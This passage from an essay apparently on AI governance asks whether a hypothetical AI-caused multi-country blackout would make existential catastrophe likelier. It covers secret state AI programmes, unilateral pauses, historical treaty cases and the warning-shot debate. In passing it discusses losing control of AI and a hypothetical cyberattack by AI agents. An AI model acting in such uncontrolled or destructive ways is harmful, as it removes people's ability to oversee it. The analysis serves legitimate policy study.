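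The argument is also weak because it never gives a company a reason to stop. Each more capable model helps attackers, which becomes a reason to build the next one for defenders. Defending against attacks also does not require releasing a model to everyone at once. A company could give it to grid operators and the maintainers of important software several months before anyone else. Anthropic might reply that small hospitals and town water companies need protection too, and that no company can vet them all. This is a fair objection to restricting access permanently, but a much weaker objection to giving some defenders a head start.

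Government funding for tools that find faults in grid software would add little to existential risk, but funding a programme to build the most capable general-purpose AI before anyone else would add much more, even if officials described both as defence.

Defensive spending can outgrow supervision, as it did in the United States after anthrax letters killed five people in 2001. The federal government spent billions of dollars on biodefence, and many more laboratories began to work with dangerous organisms. In 2009 congressional auditors found that no single agency was responsible for keeping track of these laboratories. The FBI later concluded that the letters came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, which would mean that the government responded to the attack by creating more laboratories like the one it came from. The scientist died before he could stand trial, and a National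 Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

### Moving AI work into secret programmes

Emergencies also give governments a reason to hide what they are doing. In October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without the usual court warrants. *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. If a government started a secret AI programme after the blackout and kept it hidden for as long, it could develop several generations of models before any outsider questioned it.

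Barnett and Scher think a national AI project run by the US government could apply the same safeguards everywhere and protect its models better against theft, so they rate the risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists as low. But they rate the risks of losing control of the AI, of war and of permanent authoritarian rule as high. They also warn that international inspectors would have trouble monitoring AI chips in sensitive military sites. The project would therefore make a later treaty harder to verify, even if its staff were careful.

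A secret programme can have its own overseers, such as military safety officers and legislators with security clearance, and they might well catch ordinary mistakes. They would be less likely to question the programme's main assumption, that the country must have this technology before its rival does, because most of them would probably share it. Barnett and Scher want any such project to be able to recognise when its strategy has become too dangerous and change course. They note that this could be difficult, partly because the people in charge might have to give up power.

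Fear of falling behind can also lead officials to accept more danger. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI race with China has already led AI companies to promote lower safety standards for military AI. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr held that engineers should estimate a risk and democratic institutions should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

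Ord estimates a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century, or about one in 1,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly. That is ten times Starr's limit, although an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. Khlaaf and Myers West would not accept the comparison, because they consider existential risks from AI speculative and think companies cite these risks, like the supposed race, as an excuse to set their own standards. But their account of how standards fall doesn't depend on that view. They also point out that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones, so a rule that a government relaxed for its armed forces after the blackout might later be relaxed for power stations too.

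### When one country or company holds back

A frightened government might instead halt AI development on its own territory, which would give its rivals a chance to overtake it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by employees, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, feels the same pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI companies must slow down, but also that simply not building AI would put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

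How quickly others could take over depends on how far behind they are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high as each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days. The real gaps may be larger, because Raschka could not count models that companies had kept private.

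Open-weight models are further behind at hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that gap at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier compared two other Chinese open-weight models with closed ones. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On any of these measures, the leading companies would lose their lead if they stopped for a year and everyone else kept up their pace.

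In November 2026 Anthropic tried a much smaller act of restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasoning. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called it very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

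In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they thought this was slightly too low. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93-day gap, but Anthropic's other research went on during the delay, so many improvements would be ready for the next model when training began.

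The group expected more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new model for AI research. If Anthropic kept this up throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimated would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

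These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they show why a company gains little by holding back alone. A delay short enough to barely affect the company's position also gives safety researchers little extra time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. As Lifland reads him, Amodei seems to think a slowdown in the United States could be enough. If the safety problems need only a few more months of work, Amodei may be right.

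If the leaders stopped, others would also move ahead more slowly than the gaps suggest. Developers who are behind can train their models on better models' answers, copy published methods and see which ideas have worked. With nobody ahead, they would have to make their own discoveries and might slow down. Still, a long halt would give investors, customers and researchers a reason to move to companies that continued.

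Some of those companies take fewer precautions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on tests of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, by the non-profit SaferAI. The model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses. This is evidence about misuse, but only weak evidence about whether the developer could lose control of a more capable system. Barnett and Scher add that as capable models spread, more groups can do advanced AI research, so an agreement to pause needs more parties.

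Even so, they think a halt in one country could be useful. The United States could stop first and use its lead to negotiate an international agreement, and what it gave up by stopping would show that it took the danger seriously. Lifland likewise wants the United States to pause early to show China that it is serious, then try hard to reach a deal. If China kept racing anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. If a government ordered a halt in the panic after the blackout, the halt would be less useful without a prepared proposal for what should follow.

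### How severity changes the danger

A worse disaster does not always leave more AI work unchecked, because it may stop the work as well as the inspectors. As a rough measure,

unchecked work = A × (1 − s)

Here A is the amount of advanced AI work and s is the share of it that outside inspectors can examine. The figures below are invented, with A set at 100 before the disaster.

| Situation | AI work (A) | Share inspected (s) | Unchecked work |
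|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Moderate disaster | 90 | 30% | 63 |
| Moderate disaster with emergency funding for AI | 130 | 30% | 91 |
| Severe disaster that destroys most data centres | 30 | 10% | 27 |
| Collapse of industry | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the moderate disaster, AI work falls by a tenth but the share inspected falls by half, so unchecked work rises by more than half. AI work would have to fall by about 43 per cent to keep the unchecked amount at 40. With emergency funding, the unchecked amount more than doubles. The most dangerous disaster in the table is therefore one that distracts the government and frightens it into paying for more AI, but leaves chip factories intact. The week-long blackout fits this description, and so does a pandemic, which kills people without damaging buildings or machines.

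The measure covers only the period just after the disaster, and it leaves out how careful the developers are. Thirty units of hurried work could be more dangerous than sixty units of patient work, so the severe disaster is not necessarily safer than the moderate one.

If a disaster destroyed the chip industry as well, AI development might stop for decades. The most advanced chip-printing machines have more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries, and much of the knowledge needed to build them is in the heads of a few thousand engineers. Surviving chips would wear out over the following years. The risk would then depend on what kind of society started building AI again.

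### A long stall and AI under worse institutions

Beckstead's GiveWell article describes how science could stall after a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people. Innovative research depends partly on skills that scientists learn by working beside other scientists, and this happens in fairly few places. If the disaster hit those places hardest, progress might stop for decades, or scientific culture might disappear.

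Beckstead called one version of this a "risky stall", in which another catastrophe wipes out humanity before progress resumes. The natural risk is small. Ord's estimate for natural pandemics adds up to only 0.05 per cent over a stall of 500 years. But people could still use and copy existing weapons after they had stopped inventing new ones. If that brought a hypothetical risk of 1 per cent per century, the total over 500 years would be 4.9 per cent. Beckstead also feared that an authoritarian regime might take hold during the stall and later use advanced technology to make its power permanent.

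He also worried that a catastrophe could reverse the long decline of violence between states. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme. In a more violent world that still had modern technology, states might run many secret programmes, and some of these might be AI projects.

A stall would at least give institutions more time to prepare for AI, which Mindermann hoped they would get. Beckstead thought this benefit was smaller than it looks, because it is hard to know decades in advance what work will be needed, and much of it gets easier as the technology gets closer. The quality of the people and institutions in charge would matter whenever AI arrived. Progress in 2026 supports part of this argument, since researchers can now test for dangerous behaviour in systems that their predecessors could only imagine.

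### Would civilisation recover?

The case that civilization would recover from a global catastrophe starts with food. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) gives a substantial chance that farming would continue through such a catastrophe and only a small chance that survivors would lose it for good. The first farmers took thousands of years to domesticate wild plants, but survivors of a modern disaster would already know that farming works and could find productive seeds and livestock in most parts of the world. Libraries would have books on how to use them.

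Recovery would not need many survivors either. Estimates of the smallest population that could last for many generations range from 150 to 40,000 people, who would have to live close enough together to have children. A group near the lower end could still die out from disease, natural disasters or fighting, but on a continent it would have plenty of land to expand into.

Baum and colleagues also list obstacles. Modern farming has damaged some soils and used up much of the easily mined phosphorus, an essential fertiliser. If survivors did not restore farming soon, a warmer climate could hold them back for a very long time. Farming began only in the present, unusually stable warm period between ice ages. People with mental abilities similar to ours seem to have lived through two earlier warm periods without developing it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that three warm periods are too few to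 support a firm conclusion.

Farming alone would not bring back modern prosperity or AI, and industry is less certain to return than farming. Historians Beckstead consulted disagreed about whether industry was bound to appear in the first place. David Christian thought a species able to pass large amounts of knowledge down the generations would almost inevitably learn to use fossil fuels, though he cautioned that most historians distrust claims of this kind. Joel Mokyr thought the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, and that without it nobody would have invented computers. Survivors would have the results of that culture in books, which should make a second industrial revolution easier even if Mokyr is right, but they would have less coal and oil near the surface.

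The Black Death shows that a society can come out of an enormous disaster better off in some ways. Colin Rust reminded Beckstead that survivors in western Europe had plentiful land and high wages, and that serfdom there had nearly disappeared. But Beckstead thought the plague came too early to show whether modern progress would survive a similar shock. In much of eastern Europe, landlords instead tightened serfdom in the centuries after the plague. Historians still disagree about why, but a common explanation is the relative strength of landlords and peasants.

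Survivors could redevelop AI faster than its original inventors developed it, provided that they could make chips again. They could learn the main methods from research papers, and copies of today's open-weight models might survive on hard drives around the world. Decades of research on AI safety would also be available. But a ruler who wanted a capable AI quickly could use the models and ignore the safety research, and there might be no regulator, rival laboratory or free press to object.

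## When past disasters have led states to cooperate

Governments have sometimes cooperated more closely after a disaster. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet Union and the United States both signed treaties on nuclear accidents, despite the Cold War. In the invented example of competing AI projects, a first catastrophe lowered existential risk if it strengthened coordination in more than about 71 per cent of cases. The historical cases are too few to estimate how often an AI catastrophe would strengthen coordination, but they suggest what has to be in place before a disaster for cooperation to follow.

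### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a pump failure shut down a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape as steam, while control room instruments indicated it was closed. The operators didn't know they were losing coolant, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted. The physical harm was tiny. *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), puts the average extra radiation dose for the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

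The accident changed American regulation a great deal. The NRC required plants to report serious events immediately, staffed an operations centre around the clock and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police its own safety. No treaty followed, although foreign governments studied the accident and some improved their own training and emergency plans. No dangerous fallout had crossed a border, and the United States could fix the faults by itself.

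Three Mile Island still made later treaties easier to write. According to the trade news service NucNet, the accident sped up plans at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to send expert teams to review plant safety at a government's invitation, and the agency launched these reviews in 1982. The IAEA also published voluntary guidelines, which Soviet officials helped draft, on how governments should warn one another about radioactive releases.

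On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing for nearly three days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Even so, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions on 26 September, the Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). One requires governments to warn promptly of a radioactive release that could affect another country, and the other sets out how to request and provide emergency help. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed immediately. The warning convention took effect a month later, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties.

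Negotiators could work this fast because they started from the guidelines and put off the harder question of how safe reactors should be. Their governments also wanted to restore public confidence in nuclear power, which most of them considered essential. Soviet concealment did less damage than it might have, because the fallout revealed the accident within days.

Reaching agreement quickly also made the conventions weaker. The warning convention does not cover nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers of the time promised to disclose weapons accidents that were likely to affect a neighbour. A government that has an accident can insist that others keep its information confidential. The Netherlands wanted countries to report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference postponed discussion of such proposals. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA,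 called the result the "common denominator that was achievable today". Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, judges the conventions a considerable achievement but argues that they also show how determined states were to keep control of nuclear matters at home.

A similar AI treaty would require governments to tell each other about serious incidents. That would make disputes over blame less likely but would not limit what any laboratory builds.

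### Reactor safety and the failure after Fukushima

International rules on the safety of reactors themselves took ten years. The Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force in October 1996 and contains general duties without specific technical standards. Every three years each government reports on its own plants, and the others criticise the report. In 2010 Japan reported that it had "ensured implementation" of the convention. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, judges that Japan had probably fallen short of the convention's provisions on independent regulators and safe sites. The convention gave other countries no way to force Japan to comply.

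Russia and Switzerland soon proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and reviews compulsory, but China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland tried again with an amendment to set safety targets for old reactors as well as new ones. American officials objected that many old plants would have to close because upgrading them would cost too much. Reactor vendors also lobbied their governments, each fearing that the new rules might favour a competitor's design. In February 2015 diplomats from 77 countries adopted a non-binding declaration instead, as Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reported.

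Fukushima is an important counterexample. When Switzerland proposed an amendment to the existing nuclear safety treaty, the IAEA had decades of experience and investigators knew what had happened. The amendment still failed because it would have imposed large costs on countries whose consent it needed. An AI treaty that restricted models already in use would have the same problem, since the countries and companies with the most models would lose the most.

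### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers fought regulation for a decade. In March 1985, 28 countries agreed in Vienna to share information about CFCs and to let the United Nations Environment Programme start negotiating controls. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that this was two months before British scientists published their discovery that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs, on 16 September 1987.

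States signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls that the science was still speculative and that scientists established the role of CFCs only in March 1988. The negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their talks because contradictory findings about it might have derailed the negotiations. Grevsmühl and Briday (2023) argue in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* that the hole influenced the negotiators anyway. NASA had turned 140,000 ozone measurements a day into brightly coloured maps, which made the hole look like a wound the size of a continent. Newspapers printed the maps, and scientists showed them to politicians. Robert Watson, who led the international scientific assessment, later said that the maps had affected the delegates, particularly the Europeans.

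So governments can act without being certain of a cause. But many countries made CFCs, and doubts about atmospheric chemistry did not lead to accusations against any one of them. After the week-long blackout, governments unsure of the cause would also be unsure whether a particular rival was guilty, and that doubt is much harder to set aside in negotiations.

The chemical industry also changed its position. DuPont, the largest producer, had developed substitutes that it could sell at a profit, so it came to support controls. Some manufacturers had wanted research even while they opposed regulation. According to Benedick, when the British government stopped paying for its scientists' Antarctic research in 1985, the American chemical manufacturers' association paid instead, because its members needed to know what to plan for.

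After the proof of 1988, governments extended the list of controlled substances from eight to more than 90. The protocol now has 198 parties, which have phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to UNEP, the UN programme that ran the original talks. This is the best evidence that states can restrict a profitable technology worldwide, but it gives little reason to rely on disasters to make them do so, because governments signed before anyone had measured any of the predicted harm to people.

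### The financial crisis and WannaCry

The financial crisis of 2007–08 began with bad American mortgages and wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value around the world. Governments of the largest economies, meeting as the G20, created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. In 2010 banking regulators agreed on Basel III, standards that require banks to hold more capital against losses. Banks that score above a certain level on a scale of importance to the system automatically face closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Regulators could use a similar trigger for AI models that show dangerous abilities in tests.

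Wilkinson and colleagues, whose Chatham House paper also examined COVID-19, think this response worked because four conditions held at once: the crisis hurt all the major economies, officials understood how it was spreading, the necessary institutions already existed, and emergency powers let a few officials decide quickly. They acknowledge that the response's success is disputed and that poorer countries had little say in the new rules. Basel III is not a treaty, so each country has to write the standards into its own law, and several have done so late or only in part.

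The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 affected international policy much less than British policy. It locked files at about a third of the trusts that run Britain's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Afterwards, the British government centralised its response to cyber emergencies, and the attack strengthened the position of its National Cyber Security Centre, which was less than a year old.

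The WannaCry attack produced very little new international governance. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared plan. They credit WannaCry with helping states to agree that hospitals should not be attacked, although the relevant UN norms date from 2015, before the attack. They also suggest that narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate than broad ones. That seems right for an emergency response, which specialists can organise among themselves, but governments have little reason to negotiate a treaty over a crisis that one researcher can stop in an evening.

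### What has to be in place

In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon described how governments come to make major changes. People have to recognise a problem, experts have to have a workable proposal, and the politics have to be favourable, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or a new government has taken office. These three things usually develop separately. When they come together, they open what Kingdon called a policy window. The window closes as attention moves elsewhere, so somebody must be ready to push a proposal through while it is open. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs.

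Chernobyl fits Kingdon's account well. The fallout was the problem, the IAEA's guidelines were the proposal, and the Soviet leadership's new policy of openness helped make the politics favourable. Blix and his staff were the policy entrepreneurs. But Kingdon based his theory on health and transport policy in Washington, where one government can act alone. A treaty needs favourable politics in several countries at the same time. If each of three governments were willing half the time, independently of the others, all three would be willing at once only an eighth of the time. A disaster that hurts all of them can make them willing at the same time.

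For an international agreement, the historical cases suggest five helpful conditions:

- an existing institution that has technical expertise and that rival states accept
- clear attribution, so that governments agree on the cause
- harm that crosses borders
- political alignment, meaning that the governments whose consent matters each see an advantage in agreeing
- an available solution, such as a draft text or a substitute technology

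The entries in this table are judgements, and some are debatable. The last row applies the same conditions to the week-long blackout.

| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Political alignment | Solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Voluntary reviews and guidelines |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
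| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Financial Stability Board and Basel III |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Non-binding declaration |
| WannaCry, 2017 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Very little |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Treaty with weak enforcement, 2025 |
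| AI blackout (probable) | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Unknown |

A blackout caused by AI in several countries would clearly meet the condition of harm across borders. Several governments have institutes that test AI models, and in 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, but no AI body combines technical knowledge, treaty lawyers and rival member states as the IAEA does. Researchers have proposed ways to inspect laboratories, but nobody has found one that both the American and Chinese governments accept. The cause would probably stay unclear for months, and the two governments would start out as competitors. By these conditions, the blackout looks much more like COVID-19 than like Chernobyl.

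Other AI disasters would be more likely to lead states to cooperate. If faulty trading systems froze the American, European and Chinese markets on the same day, and the systems' maker admitted the error, all the major powers would suffer and the cause would be known. The Financial Stability Board also already has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise think that an economic or infrastructure crisis that hit all the major powers equally would be the most likely to lead to comprehensive rules.

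### The argument that only a crisis will do

Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that rapid progress on binding global rules for AI may be possible only after a crisis. In their view the obstacles are political, so better summits and clearer principles will not remove them. The United States and China object to a treaty, smaller powers worry more about getting access to AI than about restricting it, and companies have far more money than regulators. The paper cites a forecast of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026, against €1 billion allocated to implementing and enforcing the European Union's AI Act. A crisis could make doing nothing worse for states than cooperating.

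They identify four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to lasting rules. Framing is whether people see the event as an isolated failure or as a threat to everyone. Authority matters because somebody must be able to decide quickly, and others must accept that person's right to decide. Pathways are the laws, forums and emergency procedures through which decisions take effect, and crises seldom create these from nothing. Incentives must stay aligned after the emergency, or governments will reverse the reforms. In the case of Fukushima, the pathways were good but the incentives were badly aligned.

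The paper describes its approach as second-best and does not present a crisis as desirable. It warns that crises often produce rules but do not reliably produce good ones.

States have sometimes cooperated without a disaster, so the claim that they do so only after one is too strong. They agreed to keep Antarctica free of military bases in 1959, and to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967, without a disaster in either place. No sudden catastrophe prompted one of the paper's own examples, the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down a group of gases that warm the climate. These agreements were easier because few countries had much to lose at the time. AI is already worth a great deal to the countries that would have to limit it, so Wilkinson and colleagues may still be right that those countries will cooperate only after a disaster.

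### Preparations and the links they protect

Their recommendations would be useful whether or not a crisis is the only route to cooperation. Each could stop a first catastrophe from leading to an existential one, at a different point in the process.

Diplomats could prepare treaty texts before a disaster, settling the main obligations and wording and dividing each text into parts that governments could combine to suit the crisis. American officials had a draft of what became the Kigali Amendment years before there was enough support for it. A prepared text would help to break the first link, between the disaster and the loss of coordination, by letting governments commit to limits in the first weeks, before they had moved their most advanced work into secret programmes. But a draft saves time only once governments want an agreement and does little otherwise. The Swiss amendment failed even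 though its text was also ready.

Governments would agree on red lines beforehand by naming unacceptable uses or levels of risk, such as AI help with designing biological weapons, and deciding what happens if someone crosses one. This would mainly help stop weak coordination from leading to more uncontrolled projects. A minister who had publicly ruled out a type of system would find it harder to fund one as an emergency defence. Clear definitions would also reduce false alarms, because officials would argue less about what counts as a violation. Red lines would have little effect on secret projects.

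**Crisis mandates for AI safety institutes.** AI safety institutes are government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, that mostly do research and test models. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give them formal emergency duties and secure funding, and want their international network to form rapid-response teams. The mandates would protect oversight, which might otherwise lapse while officials dealt with hospitals and power lines. A technical team could also help to establish the cause before politicians committed to one. However, Wilkinson and colleagues think teams from allied countries are the most feasible start, and the Chinese government would have little reason to believe such a team if it blamed a Chinese laboratory.

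Private back-channels between leaders, and between technical experts, would help keep a disputed accusation from leading to open conflict. In the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, for example, American officers might have used one to ask about the cargo before sending aircraft. During WannaCry, specialists in companies and government shared information informally, which seems to have sped up the response. American and Chinese engineers would need such channels before a disaster, since neither government would be likely to approve new ones just after it.

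These preparations protect least against the last step, in which an uncontrolled project builds a system that nobody can stop. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that developers build in "kill switches" for emergency shutdown, but a reckless or secret project is the least likely to install one that works. The preparations therefore have to succeed before that step.

### Weaknesses in the historical evidence

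The seven past events in the table are too few to establish which of the five conditions are necessary for states to cooperate. The conditions can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and several of them tend to occur together. The Montreal Protocol suggests that a proven cause is not necessary, and Fukushima suggests that institutions and a draft text are not enough.

The events are also famous, and some are famous because of what followed them, which could make cooperation after a disaster seem more common than it is. Suppose that 10 out of 100 disasters lead to an international agreement, and that historians often write about eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90. Then 47 per cent of the well-known disasters (8 of 17) led to an agreement, compared with 10 per cent of all disasters. Anyone estimating how often an AI disaster would strengthen coordination should therefore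 start well below the rate among well-known cases.

Political alignment is a particularly doubtful condition. Analysts usually infer alignment from whether governments reached an agreement, so the match between the two columns in the table is weak evidence that alignment leads to cooperation. To predict cooperation from alignment, someone would have to assess alignment before the outcome was known. In early May 1986, just after Chernobyl, an observer could easily have pointed to Soviet secrecy and Western anger and predicted that governments would fail to agree.

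None of the disasters that led to strong agreements crippled the states that had to respond. Chernobyl had killed 31 people by the time of the Vienna conference, though radiation caused more deaths later, and the Soviet government could still send a deputy premier to negotiate. In 2008 banks were failing, but finance ministries and central banks kept working and could borrow enormous sums. The evidence is therefore most relevant to a disaster about as destructive as the week-long blackout, and much less relevant to one that killed ten million people and left governments struggling to feed the survivors.

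These agreements also did not limit a technology that the main powers thought would decide which of them dominated the world. The Chernobyl conventions left out nuclear weapons, the part of nuclear technology that mattered most to the superpowers' rivalry. The Cuban missile crisis is the best counterexample. Less than a year later, in August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect most violations from outside the other's territory, and both went on testing underground, so neither had to admit inspectors or give up its weapons. Governments might accept limits on AI on similar terms, but violations would be much harder to detect from outside.

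## Whether an AI disaster would work as a warning

A warning shot is an event short of existential catastrophe that makes a larger future danger evident to the public or governments. If the week-long blackout served as one, it could lower existential risk even though it killed people. Some philosophers argue that an early AI failure might be better than a late one even if nobody learned from it.

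### The case for failing early

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk. Chalk is a safety device and will help her climb higher, but it won't prevent the fall. She will break a few bones without it but may die with it, so an onlooker who cares about her should refuse.

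AI safety work could have the same effect as the chalk. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen at some point. The paper suggests counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. With safety work, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails than it would be without.
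4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not work on AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks absurd, and they ask readers which premise is false. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking front doors, because neither precaution involves something that grows more dangerous over time.

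The easiest premise to doubt is that failure is certain. Even if a late failure would do ten times as much harm as an early one, safety work would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a late failure below 10 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it could, because safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They compare this to darts, where hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target at all. Safety also depends on programmers, regulators and off switches, all of which sometimes fail.

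Aviation became safer as it grew. Airlines now carry many times more passengers than in the early 1970s, often in larger aircraft, and fewer people die in crashes each year. But investigators learned much of what made flying safe from earlier crashes, so aviation also supports the view that early failures are useful.

The third premise holds for some kinds of safety work but not others. Methods that make an AI system dependable enough to sell resemble chalk, and the paper notes that AI that seems safe attracts funding and so arrives sooner. A treaty that capped the power of AI systems would be more like persuading the climber to stay near the ground. The paper itself mentions bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of its argument.

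The AI failures that do the least harm may also be the least likely to change anyone's behaviour. Cappelen and colleagues compare AI failures to a climber's falls. A climber who falls four feet may learn very little, while one who breaks an ankle will probably change her approach. Defenders of safety work can use this to argue that a later, worse failure would at least teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn fast enough, and they call it "somewhat naive" to hope that one bad fall would end all climbing, though they admit they have no conclusive argument.

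### If an early failure makes later ones likelier

Unlike the lone climber's fall, an AI failure could make others hurry, by setting governments against each other and pushing projects into secrecy. The paper allows for such effects in a footnote on nuclear safety, which says that the calculation would change if one accident triggered others.

An example from Cappelen and colleagues shows how much a disaster's effect on later risk could matter. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack would then be the larger one on the town. They add that the choice becomes harder if the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself. Considering only the village and the town, letting the village die would save lives on balance only if it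 cut the chance of the town's destruction by more than 6.7 percentage points (2,000 divided by 30,000). The village's destruction could also increase the risk to the town. If the terrorist found explosives in the ruins and became 6.7 points more likely to destroy the town, the expected death toll from losing the village would be about 4,000, twice the number killed in the village itself.

The same comparison for AI is

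expected deaths = h + r × L

For existential risk, the size of the first AI failure matters much less than what people do after it. Suppose that, if humanity survived, an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one 10 million, with 8 billion people alive. The early failure would kill 9.99 million fewer people, or about 0.12 per cent of the population. But the early failure would cause more expected deaths if it left the total chance of extinction, from that failure or a later one, even 0.13 percentage points higher than the late failure would. Counting future generations would make the increase needed smaller still.

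If a serious failure is certain, as Cappelen and colleagues believe, the case for an early one is stronger, because the alternative is a later failure with more powerful AI. The earlier threshold, that coordination must strengthen in more than about 71 per cent of cases, came from comparing an early failure with no first catastrophe and an existential risk of 9.75 per cent. If the later failure would bring a risk of 15 per cent, for example, an early one would lower the risk if it strengthened coordination in more than about 51 per cent of cases. If the later failure would bring a 25 per cent risk, 13 per cent of cases would be enough. The 71 per cent threshold still applies if good policy can avoid a serious failure altogether.

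### Eight conditions for a useful warning

Sceptics who want an immediate halt to the most advanced AI development have proposed eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to lead to an effective response. The table gives judgements of whether the blackout meets each condition, assuming that AI agents caused it with a cyberattack.

| Condition | Meaning | The blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening | Partly: hackers have cut power before, but never for a week in several countries |
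| Timely | It happens while governments can still prevent something worse | Uncertain |
| Visceral | People feel it or can easily picture it | Yes |
| Sudden | The harm comes all at once | Yes, unless smaller outages come first |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believed | Partly: experts have warned of such attacks for years |
| Blamed on AI | People think AI caused it, rightly or wrongly | Probably |
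| Backlash | Anger turns against further AI development | Doubtful |
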